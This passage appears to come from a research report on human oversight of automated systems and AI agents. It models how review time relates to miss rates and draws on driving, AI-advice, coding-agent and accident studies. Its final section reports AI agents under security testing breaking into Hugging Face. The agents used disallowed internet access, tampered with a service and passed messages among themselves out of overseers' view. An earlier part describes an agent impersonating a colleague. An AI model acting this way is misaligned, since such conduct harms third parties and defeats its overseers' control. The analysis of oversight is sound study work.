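| 30 seconds | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 1 minute | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 minutes | 0.16 | 0.5 |
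| 5 minutes | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.000009 | 0.01 |

Swain's curve puts the chance of a miss at 100 per cent for any window of one minute or less, however simple the check. The chance falls to 1 per cent at 20 minutes on that curve, compared with about five minutes under the lognormal formula.

Analysts can adjust Swain's curve with multipliers, but with a window this short the estimate then depends almost entirely on the ratings that set them. *Enhanced Bayesian THERP* (Holmberg, Bladh and colleagues, 2010) multiplies Swain's value by five factors for procedures, training, feedback from the plant, mental load and communication, and caps the result at 1. The most favourable ratings multiply together to 1/250. If the starting value at one minute is 1.0, the estimated failure probability is 0.004 for a reviewer with the best rating on everything and 1.0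 for one with ordinary ratings.

The ratings can still be informative. Holmberg and colleagues predicted a failure probability of 0.52 for the four-minute Halden task that every crew failed, and 0.06 for the one that every crew passed. They conclude that a time-reliability curve is feasible when the window is well defined and fairly short. But their shortest window, four minutes, is 40 times as long as the 6 seconds a reviewer would have for each action of an agent that takes ten actions a minute.

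At that pace, the hypothetical reviewer catches about one harmful action in 2,000. To catch 99 in 100 within 6 seconds, the reviewer would need a median response time of 1.2 seconds, but stopping an action by mouse takes about three seconds even for someone who already knows it is harmful.

### The window for a chosen miss rate

A designer may prefer to start from an acceptable miss rate and ask how long the window must be. Turning the formula round gives

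t = m × exp(z × sigma),

where m is the median and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the chosen probability. For 1 per cent z is 2.33, so the exponent is 1.63 and the window is 5.1 times the median.

| Acceptable miss rate | z | Window, in medians | Window for the invented reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.5 | 147 s |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5.1 | 306 s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 8.7 | 522 s |
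| 0.01% | 3.72 | 13.5 | 811 s |

Each further tenfold cut in misses adds more review time than the last: 159 seconds, then 216, then 289. The agent must wait through the review window on every action, harmful or not. If it would otherwise take ten actions a minute, and each must wait for the one before, a 306-second window turns an hour's work into 51 hours.

As in the control room, the mean is an unsafe guide to how long the window should be. The invented reviewer's mean time is 77 seconds, but 28 per cent of harmful actions would get through a 90-second window.

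Wrong judgements add to this. If the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful action in twenty, no window meets the 1 per cent target.

### The price of delay

A miss rate of 1 per cent may be far too strict for an agent that sorts files and far too loose for one that moves money. Putting a price on both delay and harm gives a way to choose. Let c be the cost of holding an action for one second and L the expected loss from an action that nobody reviews, which is the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the damage. The cost of a window of length t is

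C(t) = c × t + L × P(T > t).

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. An extra second catches the harmful actions that the reviewer would have spotted during exactly that second, and their share is the density f(t) of the response time. The cost is lowest where the extra second saves just what it costs:

L × f(t) = c.

For the lognormal distribution, f(t) = exp(−(ln(t/m))² / (2 sigma²)) / (t × sigma × √(2π)), and taking logarithms of the condition gives a quadratic equation in ln(t/m). The solution that minimises the cost is

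t = m × exp(−sigma² + sigma × √(sigma² + 2K)), with K = ln(L / (c × m × sigma × √(2π))).

Suppose that holding an action costs 2 cents a second, or $72 an hour, and that one action in 100 is harmful and does $1,000 of damage, so L is $10. Then K is 1.56 and the best window is 139 seconds. For each action, the delay costs $2.78, and the 12 per cent of harmful actions that reviewers still miss cost an average of $1.15. The total is $3.93, compared with $10 for no review.

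The quadratic's other solution, at about 10 seconds, is a maximum of the cost. A 10-second window costs $10.15 an action, more than no window, because the delay adds to the cost and the reviewer catches almost nothing in that time. With these prices, any window under about 16 seconds costs more than letting the agent run without review.

The best window grows slowly as the stakes rise:

| Expected loss per unreviewed action | Best window | Miss probability | Total cost per action |
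|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | none | 1.0 | $1.00 |
| $3 | 79 s | 0.35 | $2.62 |
| $10 | 139 s | 0.12 | $3.93 |
| $100 | 273 s | 0.015 | $6.98 |
| $1,000 | 451 s | 0.002 | $11.00 |

With an expected loss of $1, no review window is worth its cost. The density peaks at 0.012 per second, at 37 seconds, so an extra second of waiting saves at most 1.2 cents but costs 2 cents.

The best review window is zero until the expected loss reaches the break-even point of $2.38, where it jumps to 67 seconds. A window between zero and 67 seconds is never the best choice. As a rule of thumb, when sigma is 0.7, a fixed delay is worthwhile only if the expected loss from an unreviewed action is more than twice the cost of holding the action for the reviewer's median time.

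The condition can also be used in reverse, which may be its most practical use. A designer who insists on a 1 per cent miss rate, and therefore a 306-second review window, is acting as if an unreviewed action had an expected loss of about $160. If the designer thinks one action in 1,000 is harmful, the 1 per cent target makes sense only if each harmful action does about $160,000 of damage.

### Holding, delaying or stopping afterwards

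The same prices let us compare the three oversight arrangements. If clearing a harmless action takes as long as spotting a harmful one, the average wait for approval is the mean of 77 seconds. For interruption, we assume that undoing an action is free and complete. The comparison also leaves out the reviewer's wages and the cost of stopping harmless actions by mistake.

| Arrangement, with an expected loss of $10 | Cost of delay | Cost of misses | Total |
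|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Fixed delay of 139 s | $2.78 | $1.15 | $3.93 |
| Fixed delay of 306 s | $6.12 | $0.10 | $6.22 |
| Delay of up to 306 s that the reviewer can end early | $1.51 | $0.10 | $1.61 |
| Hold until the reviewer approves | $1.53 | $0 | $1.53 |
| Stop afterwards, harm reversible for 1 minute | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Stop afterwards, harm reversible for 5 minutes | $0 | $0.11 | $0.11 |

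A fixed delay causes a large loss because every harmless action waits the full time. Letting the reviewer release actions early cuts the combined loss from delays and harmful actions by about three-quarters for the 306-second window. Requiring approval cuts it slightly more, because no harmful action goes through by default.

That advantage depends on the reviewer reading each action. But even if the reviewer approved 24 per cent of harmful actions without reading them, approval would do at least as well as the best fixed delay with perfect judgement.

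Stopping an action afterwards is the most efficient arrangement if the harm stays reversible for more than about two minutes, but it is nearly useless if that time is only seconds. Designers may therefore gain more from making actions reversible than from lengthening the countdown. As with reactor crews, the average time available can be misleading. If half of the harmful actions are reversible for 30 seconds and half for 270, the miss rate is 43 per cent, whereas the formula gives 10 per cent at the average of 150 seconds.

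### When actions have to wait their turn

So far the reviewer has been free whenever an action arrived. Suppose instead that actions arrive at random, on average 0.8 a minute, and that a review takes one minute on average, with exponentially distributed times. The textbook model of a single queue then gives the probability that an action is still undecided after t minutes:

P(T > t) = exp(−(1 − 0.8) × t).

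After five minutes, the undecided share is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. Without a queue, it would be exp(−5), or 0.7 per cent. The reviewer with a queue works just as fast and is idle for a fifth of the day, but cases arrive at random, so some come close together and have to wait.

| Actions arriving per minute | Average time to a decision | Still undecided after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | 1 minute | 0.7% |
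| 0.2 | 1.25 minutes | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 0.8 | 5 minutes | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10 minutes | 61% |

To keep the last column at 1 per cent, the reviewer could take only about five actions an hour.

The 37 per cent figure applies if every action stays in the queue until the reviewer decides on it, as it does under approval. In a timed veto, an action goes ahead when its window runs out and can then leave the screen, which shortens the queue for the rest. In that case about 10 per cent of actions get through a five-minute window undecided, still about fifteen times the share without a queue. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue helps far more, cutting the share undecided after five minutes from 37 per cent to 1.2 per cent, because a long review by one person no longer blocks everything behind it.

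The queue also removes approval's price advantage. At 2 cents a second, an average wait of five minutes costs $6.00 per action, compared with $1.20 for a review without a queue. The reviewer from the earlier tables would do worse, because a median review time of 60 seconds means an average of 77 seconds, which allows at most 47 reviews an hour. At 0.8 actions a minute, 48 actions arrive each hour, so the backlog grows for as long as the agent works.

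These formulas stop working when arrivals come in bursts, as they might when one instruction sets off thirty actions. A designer can then use a simulation, as Boring and colleagues describe for control rooms. A virtual operator runs through the task many times, each run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure, and the share of failures is used as the error probability.

### Which results survive a different curve

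The lognormal shape is an assumption too. Kim and Kim (2023), in *Which Distribution Best Describes Human Performance Time?*, reviewed studies that had fitted several distributions to measured times. Lognormal fitted best for operators in Korean and Indian reactor simulators and for repairs to combat equipment. An exponential distribution fitted the repair times of missile batteries, and a Weibull fitted 26 timings of apartment fires from the crew's arrival to complete suppression. Kim and Kim conclude that lognormal is a good choice in most cases. That is reasonable for the middle of the range, but the two simulator samples had 30 and 17 timings, too few to learn much about one response in 100. None of the people timed were checking a machine's decisions.

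The next table repeats the main calculations with other curves, all with a median of 60 seconds. The two Weibull curves come from the human cognitive reliability model.

| Curve | Missed at 6 s | Window for 1% | Window for 0.1% | Best window at $10 | Missed at the best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma 0.38 | over 99.99% | 145 s | 194 s | 116 s | 4% |
| Lognormal, sigma 0.57 | over 99.99% | 226 s | 349 s | 133 s | 8% |
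| Lognormal, sigma 0.7 | 99.95% | 306 s | 522 s | 139 s | 12% |
| Lognormal, sigma 1.0 | 98.9% | 614 s | 1,319 s | 140 s | 20% |
| Weibull, rule-based | 100% | 233 s | 345 s | 133 s | 9% |
| Weibull, knowledge-based | 100% | 350 s | 561 s | 140 s | 14% |
| Exponential | 93% | 399 s | 598 s | 152 s | 17% |

Six seconds is far too short on every curve. Even under the exponential distribution, which favours short reviews by giving the reviewer the same chance of spotting the problem in the first second as in any later one, the reviewer would miss 93 per cent of problems.

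The best window also changes little, staying between 116 and 152 seconds, because it lies at about twice the median, where the curves are still close together. For the lognormal curves, the break-even loss stays between about $2.10 and $2.40. The miss rate at the best window varies more, from 4 to 20 per cent, so a designer could set nearly the right delay and still badly misjudge how safe it is.

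The review window needed to meet a strict target depends heavily on the choice of curve, because strict targets lie in the tail. The windows range from 145 to 614 seconds for a 1 per cent miss rate, and from 194 to 1,319 seconds for 0.1 per cent. A designer who promises a miss rate of one in 1,000 is relying mainly on an assumption about the slowest reviewers.

Every result depends on the median, and the 60-second value is a guess. The target windows are proportional to the median, so a median of 120 seconds doubles them. The best window at $10 rises less, from 139 to 209 seconds, but misses at that window rise from 12 to 21 per cent.

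Dougherty and Fragola (1988), in *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability*, include this doubt in the curve by multiplying the lognormal response time by a second lognormal factor, with a median of 1, that represents uncertainty about the model. The product is also lognormal, and its sigma is the square root of the sum of the two squared sigmas. If the designer is 90 per cent sure that the true median lies between 26 and 137 seconds, the second sigma is 0.5 and the combined sigma is 0.86. The best window at $10 is almost unchanged at 141 seconds, but the window for a 1 per cent miss rate grows from 306 seconds to 444.

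## Controlled experiments on people who check automated work against the clock

The invented reviewer's 60-second median was a guess, and the calculation assumed that people work at the same pace however long the review window is. Experiments can test both. The largest set of response times measured in seconds comes from drivers taking back control from an automated car. Smaller experiments have put a timer on people receiving AI advice, or recorded how long programmers spend checking a coding agent's work.

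### Drivers taking back control

When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, the driver has to take over. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes the takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget is the time available before the car would hit something or leave the conditions it can drive in.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average take-over times. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers.

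Some studies tested two conditions that differed in only one respect, and comparing them shows what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
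| Being able to see the takeover coming | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice is the most important one to consider when interpreting the others, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. The pooled averages therefore probably understate how long a driver needs to take over for the first time.

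Nearly all the studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, gives the same average of 2.72 seconds and notes that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. Reactor researchers also worry that their crews' simulator times may differ from those in real plants.

### Fitting a lognormal curve to takeovers

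Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fits their 520 averages better than a normal one. Their data also give a rough sigma for individual drivers. Ten studies reported only a median, so they multiplied those medians by 1.123, the typical ratio of mean to median in 14 studies that gave both. For a lognormal distribution that ratio equals exp(sigma²/2), so

sigma = √(2 × ln 1.123) = 0.48.

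This is between EPRI's averages of 0.38 and 0.57 for two types of response by pressurized water reactor crews, although the drivers responded in seconds and most of the crews in minutes.

Sigma also seems to change little as the task gets longer. Zhang and colleagues quote one experiment in which drivers braked at a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and another in which drivers who had a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If the times are lognormal, the sigmas are 0.27 and 0.45, so sigma less than doubled while the average rose 23-fold. Across 397 conditions the standard deviation rose with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), as expected if sigma were roughly constant. So EPRI's practice of measuring time in multiples of the median seems to work for responses of a few seconds too.

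With an average of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.72/1.123, or 2.42 seconds. A designer usually does not know which experimental condition a driver will resemble, and the averages vary between conditions, with a sigma of about 0.50. Combining this with the sigma of 0.48 within a condition gives √(0.48² + 0.50²) = 0.69, around a median of 2.14 seconds. That sigma happens to be almost the same as the invented reviewer's.

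| Time budget | Late, in a typical known condition (sigma 0.48) | Late, in an unknown condition (sigma 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 33% | 31% |
| 5 s | 7% | 11% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 s | 0.16% | 1.3% |

The last column is probably still too low for long budgets. One of the 520 averages was 19.79 seconds, but a lognormal curve with their mean and spread gives about one chance in 80,000 of an average that long. Studies also left out drivers who never reacted, which pulls the averages down. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which non-emergency takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a heavy tail of slow responses.

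### Drivers use the time they are given

In driving experiments, response time depends on the time available, whereas all the curves in the earlier sections treat it as a property of only the task and the people. The following averages come from a review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. The last two columns apply the lognormal formula with a sigma of 0.48, first to the pace drivers kept under each time budget, and then to the pace they kept when they had only 3 seconds.

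| Time budget | Average take-over time | Late, at the actual pace | Late, at the 3-second pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 5% | 0.2% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3% | 0.01% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 2% | 0.003% |

A fixed time-reliability curve predicts that lateness will almost vanish as the time budget grows from 3 to 7 seconds, but at the pace drivers kept, it doesn't fall at all. These averages come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but in comparisons within single studies, drivers were also 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time.

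Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can react from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel. That is a sensible use of the time, and an earlier review they cite linked longer time budgets to better control of the car as well as to slower takeovers. According to the review, less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. Several studies found that some drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard, when the budget was short or their minds were busy.

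A take-over time measures how late a driver responds, but is a poor measure of the driver's judgement. These experiments also have no false alarms to count, because the pooled studies cover only necessary takeovers. A person reviewing an AI agent has the harder job of deciding whether any response is needed.

### AI advice with a timer on the screen

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people recruited online solved logic puzzles, choosing a medicine for a sick alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, a workable but inferior one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some of them saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero, but they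 could carry on after that.

The miss rate is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants accepted:

| When the AI's advice appeared | Countdown | Average time per puzzle | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the participant answered | No | 76 s | 41% |
| Before the participant answered | Yes | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 s | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 s | 44% |

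Nobody could be late, so every miss was a wrong judgement. Where the advice came first, people with a countdown accepted 59 per cent of the poor advice. People without one spent 85 per cent more time on each puzzle and still accepted 41 per cent. If the misses had been late responses on a lognormal curve with a sigma of 0.7, that much extra time would have cut them to about 26 per cent. Two time conditions are too few to show where the gain from extra time levels off.

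How people used their time seems to have mattered more than how much they had. Under the countdown, participants who had to give their own answer first took 14 seconds longer and accepted poor advice 15 percentage points less often. The other participants improved only slightly more when they had 35 extra seconds to read freely. If a designer can add half a minute to a review, asking reviewers for a prediction before showing them the agent's action might help more than just giving them the extra time.

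The problem barely affected average accuracy. Among people who saw the advice first, accuracy was 0.77 without the countdown and 0.74 with it, because the AI was usually right, so people who agreed with it were usually right too. Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy, response time and acceptance of poor advice, but not how often people rejected good advice, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

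In an earlier experiment, the countdown switched on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. The increase in misses was smaller than in the later experiment and not statistically significant. People who had worked against the countdown kept up the quicker pace after it disappeared, which suggests that reviewers who get used to rushing may not use extra time when they have it.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) separated the time limit on studying the problem before a first answer from the time limit on revising that answer after seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time to study the problem did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and less time to revise usually made them rely on it less. These results fit a simple explanation, that people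 who are short of time stay with whatever is already in place. In these experiments that was their own first answer, but under a timed veto it is the agent's action.

Pathologists have shown the same tendency to rely on AI. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a timer. The timer made the experts rely more on the AI. It also weakened their tendency to favour advice that matched their own first estimate, perhaps because people in a hurry follow advice whether they agree with it or not.

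*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure markedly hurt performance when participants in a pathology experiment worked alone, and less clearly when they had an AI's help. But under pressure they relied more on the AI, including when it was wrong, which may have made the resulting errors more severe. A deadline may therefore change the kind of errors as well as the number, with people making fewer mistakes of their own and accepting more of the AI's.

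None of these experiments tested people at more than two levels of time pressure. Some evidence also suggests that people may not use extra time when they have it. In an experiment with 393 people, described by the University of Chicago, participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for a critical-thinking task. Those who could use a language model from the start seemed not to think further about the argument even when they had enough time, and they went back to the source documents less often once they began writing.

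### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, set no deadline. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks by instructing a coding agent and deciding when its work was ready to hand over. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

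Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of test statements written by a language model.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of this difference is a result of catching the defect, because participants chose their own times and anyone who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair. The averages therefore don't show how much extra time reduces misses. Measuring that would take an experiment that assigned 5 minutes to some reviewers and 10 to others.

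The records of what participants did are more informative. The counts below follow from the figures that Dissanayake and colleagues give for each stage of checking:

| How the review of a silent defect ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Missed, without any check aimed at what the task specifically required | 29 |
| Missed, after checks on a relevant risk that did not expose the defect | 5 |
| Missed, although a check had exposed it | 5 |
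| Noticed but not successfully repaired | 4 |
| Repaired | 28 |

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, however many times a participant did it. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In the 29 tasks in the first row, which account for two-thirds of the misses, participants needed a different check more than they needed extra time.

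The two rounds of the experiment support this reading. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They went beyond the compulsory tests about as often as before (on 92 per cent of tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second), but more of their checks were relevant. Some of the gain may be due to practice with the interface or a difference between tasks.

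Lateness did not cause these misses, so a time-reliability curve would give this task a failure probability of practically zero. Adding a wrong-judgement rate of 61 per cent to the earlier cost calculation, with the same prices and an expected loss of $10 per unreviewed action, shortens the best fixed delay from 139 seconds to about 93. The total cost rises from $3.93 to $8.96, little better than the $10 for no review at all. In this model, a designer who learns that reviewers miss most defects should shorten the review window rather than lengthen it, because the same delay catches fewer defects. The 61 per cent comes from reviews that took minutes, so reviewers with a 93-second window might well do worse.

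### Planted faults and known answers

To count misses, an experimenter must know the right answer in advance, usually because someone planted the fault. The miss rate depends heavily on which faults the experimenter chose. Participants in the coding experiment repaired the silent defect in 75 per cent of attempts at the billing task but in only 8 per cent at another, a difference that the pilot sessions had not revealed. The overall 61 per cent is an average over six defects, and a different six could easily have given 40 or 80.

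Faults are also far more common in the laboratory than they should be in an agent that people trust enough to use. Four of the six coding tasks contained a defect, and 40 per cent of the advice in the puzzle experiment was inferior or wrong. Rarer faults may be harder to catch. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to make a reviewer less careful, and someone reviewing an agent's work may see hundreds of correct tasks in a row.

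Low stakes have the opposite effect, raising miss rates in the laboratory. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more on a serious one. Experiments can pay a bonus for good work, as Swaroop and colleagues did, but they cannot reproduce responsibility for a payment or a patient. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so laboratory miss rates could be too high or too low for real reviewers. Field records, in which nobody planted the faults, are the obvious place to look for an answer.

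The tasks were also short and self-contained. Every puzzle showed all the information needed to solve it, and every coding task involved one function. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. They used a language model to trace each failure to its source, so individual attributions may be wrong. The typical fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and its visible symptom typically appeared two-thirds of the run's length later. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure.

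In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the start of the clock by deciding when the faulty work appears on the screen. The start is harder to identify in an agent run that Wang and colleagues describe. The agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited for an answer over 81 further turns, until the run ended after 22 minutes. A reviewer could have started the clock at the renaming, at the misdirected message or at some point in the wait, and each choice would have left a different amount of time.

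## Records from deployed systems and accidents: how long people took to notice

In an accident, nobody introduces the fault on purpose or times the response, so response times have to be reconstructed afterwards. Four times matter: when the automated action began, when the first usable cue appeared, when someone understood what was happening, and when someone stopped it. Records of a trading failure in 2012, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and two AI incidents in 2026 contain most of these times. The time when someone understood what was happening is missing most often, although it is the one that a diagnosis curve predicts.

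In all of these events, the automation acted first and people could only interrupt it, so the events are evidence about interruption but not about approval or a timed veto.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that did this work. One technician missed the eighth, which kept an old, defective program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what followed in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

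Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the server software and the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had already filled the customer's request. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

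Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large one came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits it was meant to help them enforce, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those servers too.

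The SEC does not give the minute of that mistake or the minute at which anyone understood the fault. The 45 minutes are an upper limit on the time from the opening to the diagnosis, because staff may have known the cause for part of that period while they were still trying to remove it.

Knight's staff could have stopped the harm without knowing its cause by disconnecting the system from the market. A reactor crew usually has to diagnose an accident before it can choose the right response, but a supervisor with an off switch only needs to see that something is badly wrong. Knight had no procedure for incidents like this one, and its staff searched for the fault while the orders continued. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

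Knight's case also doesn't have a single time available. Harm that grows steadily has no deadline after which a response is useless, and the expected harm is

expected harm = harm per minute × mean response time.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The lognormal curve that fits the early part of Swain's table has a median diagnosis time of 4.3 minutes and a mean of about 5.3. A team that matched that curve would have lost about $55 million on average, even if it could disconnect the system as soon as it had a diagnosis.

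An automatic limit would have made the loss much smaller. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they passed $2 million in under a second.

### What certification assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX had flight-control software that moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pitched too high. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019 after a false reading from one sensor on each flight triggered the software. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), examines what the manufacturer had expected of the pilots.

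Boeing, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and "take immediate action" against it. "Immediate" does not specify a number of seconds, so no one could compare the assumption with a measured distribution of response times. In a risk calculation, the assumption amounts to setting the probability of a late response to zero.

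The pilots reacted within seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic nose-down input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to trim the nose back up about 3 seconds after it ended. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, the software pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each input, but only partly for the last few.

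Crews could counter the movement without understanding it. The right procedure was to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same faulty reading, worked this out after several inputs from the software and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. The NTSB records no use of the switches on the accident flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second input and moved them shortly afterwards, but the aircraft was still out of trim and hard to hold level. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim worked again, which suggests that the switches were no longer off, and five seconds later the software pushed the nose down once more. The Lion Air crash may have been a failure of diagnosis, but the Ethiopian crew lost control after they had diagnosed the problem.

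Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only by moving the stabilizer. It had not simulated the false sensor reading. On the real flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and had an indication that the nose was going down, all of which fit a stabilizer fault. The pilots in the air also had warnings that pointed to other faults. The simulator test measured response time on a different and easier task, so its result can be wrong for the real flights, just as a median from one power plant can be wrong for another.

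The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. It noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method available for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. Nuclear analysts had been using THERP for almost twenty years by then. Swain's curve would have been a crude tool for a cockpit, but it gives no credit for a diagnosis within a minute, so it would have openly contradicted the word "immediate".

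### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the timeline in a technical report OpenAI later published, the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded step against the company came early on Monday 13 July.

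OpenAI had several chances to see that something was wrong, some of them well before the intrusion:

| Date (2026) | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed an agent using a shared message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the security test and advised that it need not stop |
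| 5 July | A service failed after heavy use by agents, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found signs of tampering, took the service offline and revoked credentials; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, source unknown | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
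| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved | OpenAI recognised the likely link and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI recognized its part nine days after the first disclosure, but only about a day after the alert of 19 July. The stop on 19 July came 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

The June alert is the clearest case of a wrong judgement, because staff investigated it two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Incident leaders also did not realize at the time that the agents were passing messages to one another, although a team had seen some of this in May. A single control-room crew would have had both pieces of information.

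Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to act on the alert of 19 July. It came at about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in California, where OpenAI is based, which may explain part of the delay. OpenAI's timeline has eight entries between the alert and the first stop. In the last entry, the agents solved their assigned problem, three minutes before responders acted. OpenAI shut down its other work with that family of models by 23 July and found one more copy still running on 29 July.

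Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July or later, the agents had by then been taking data for at least 43 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

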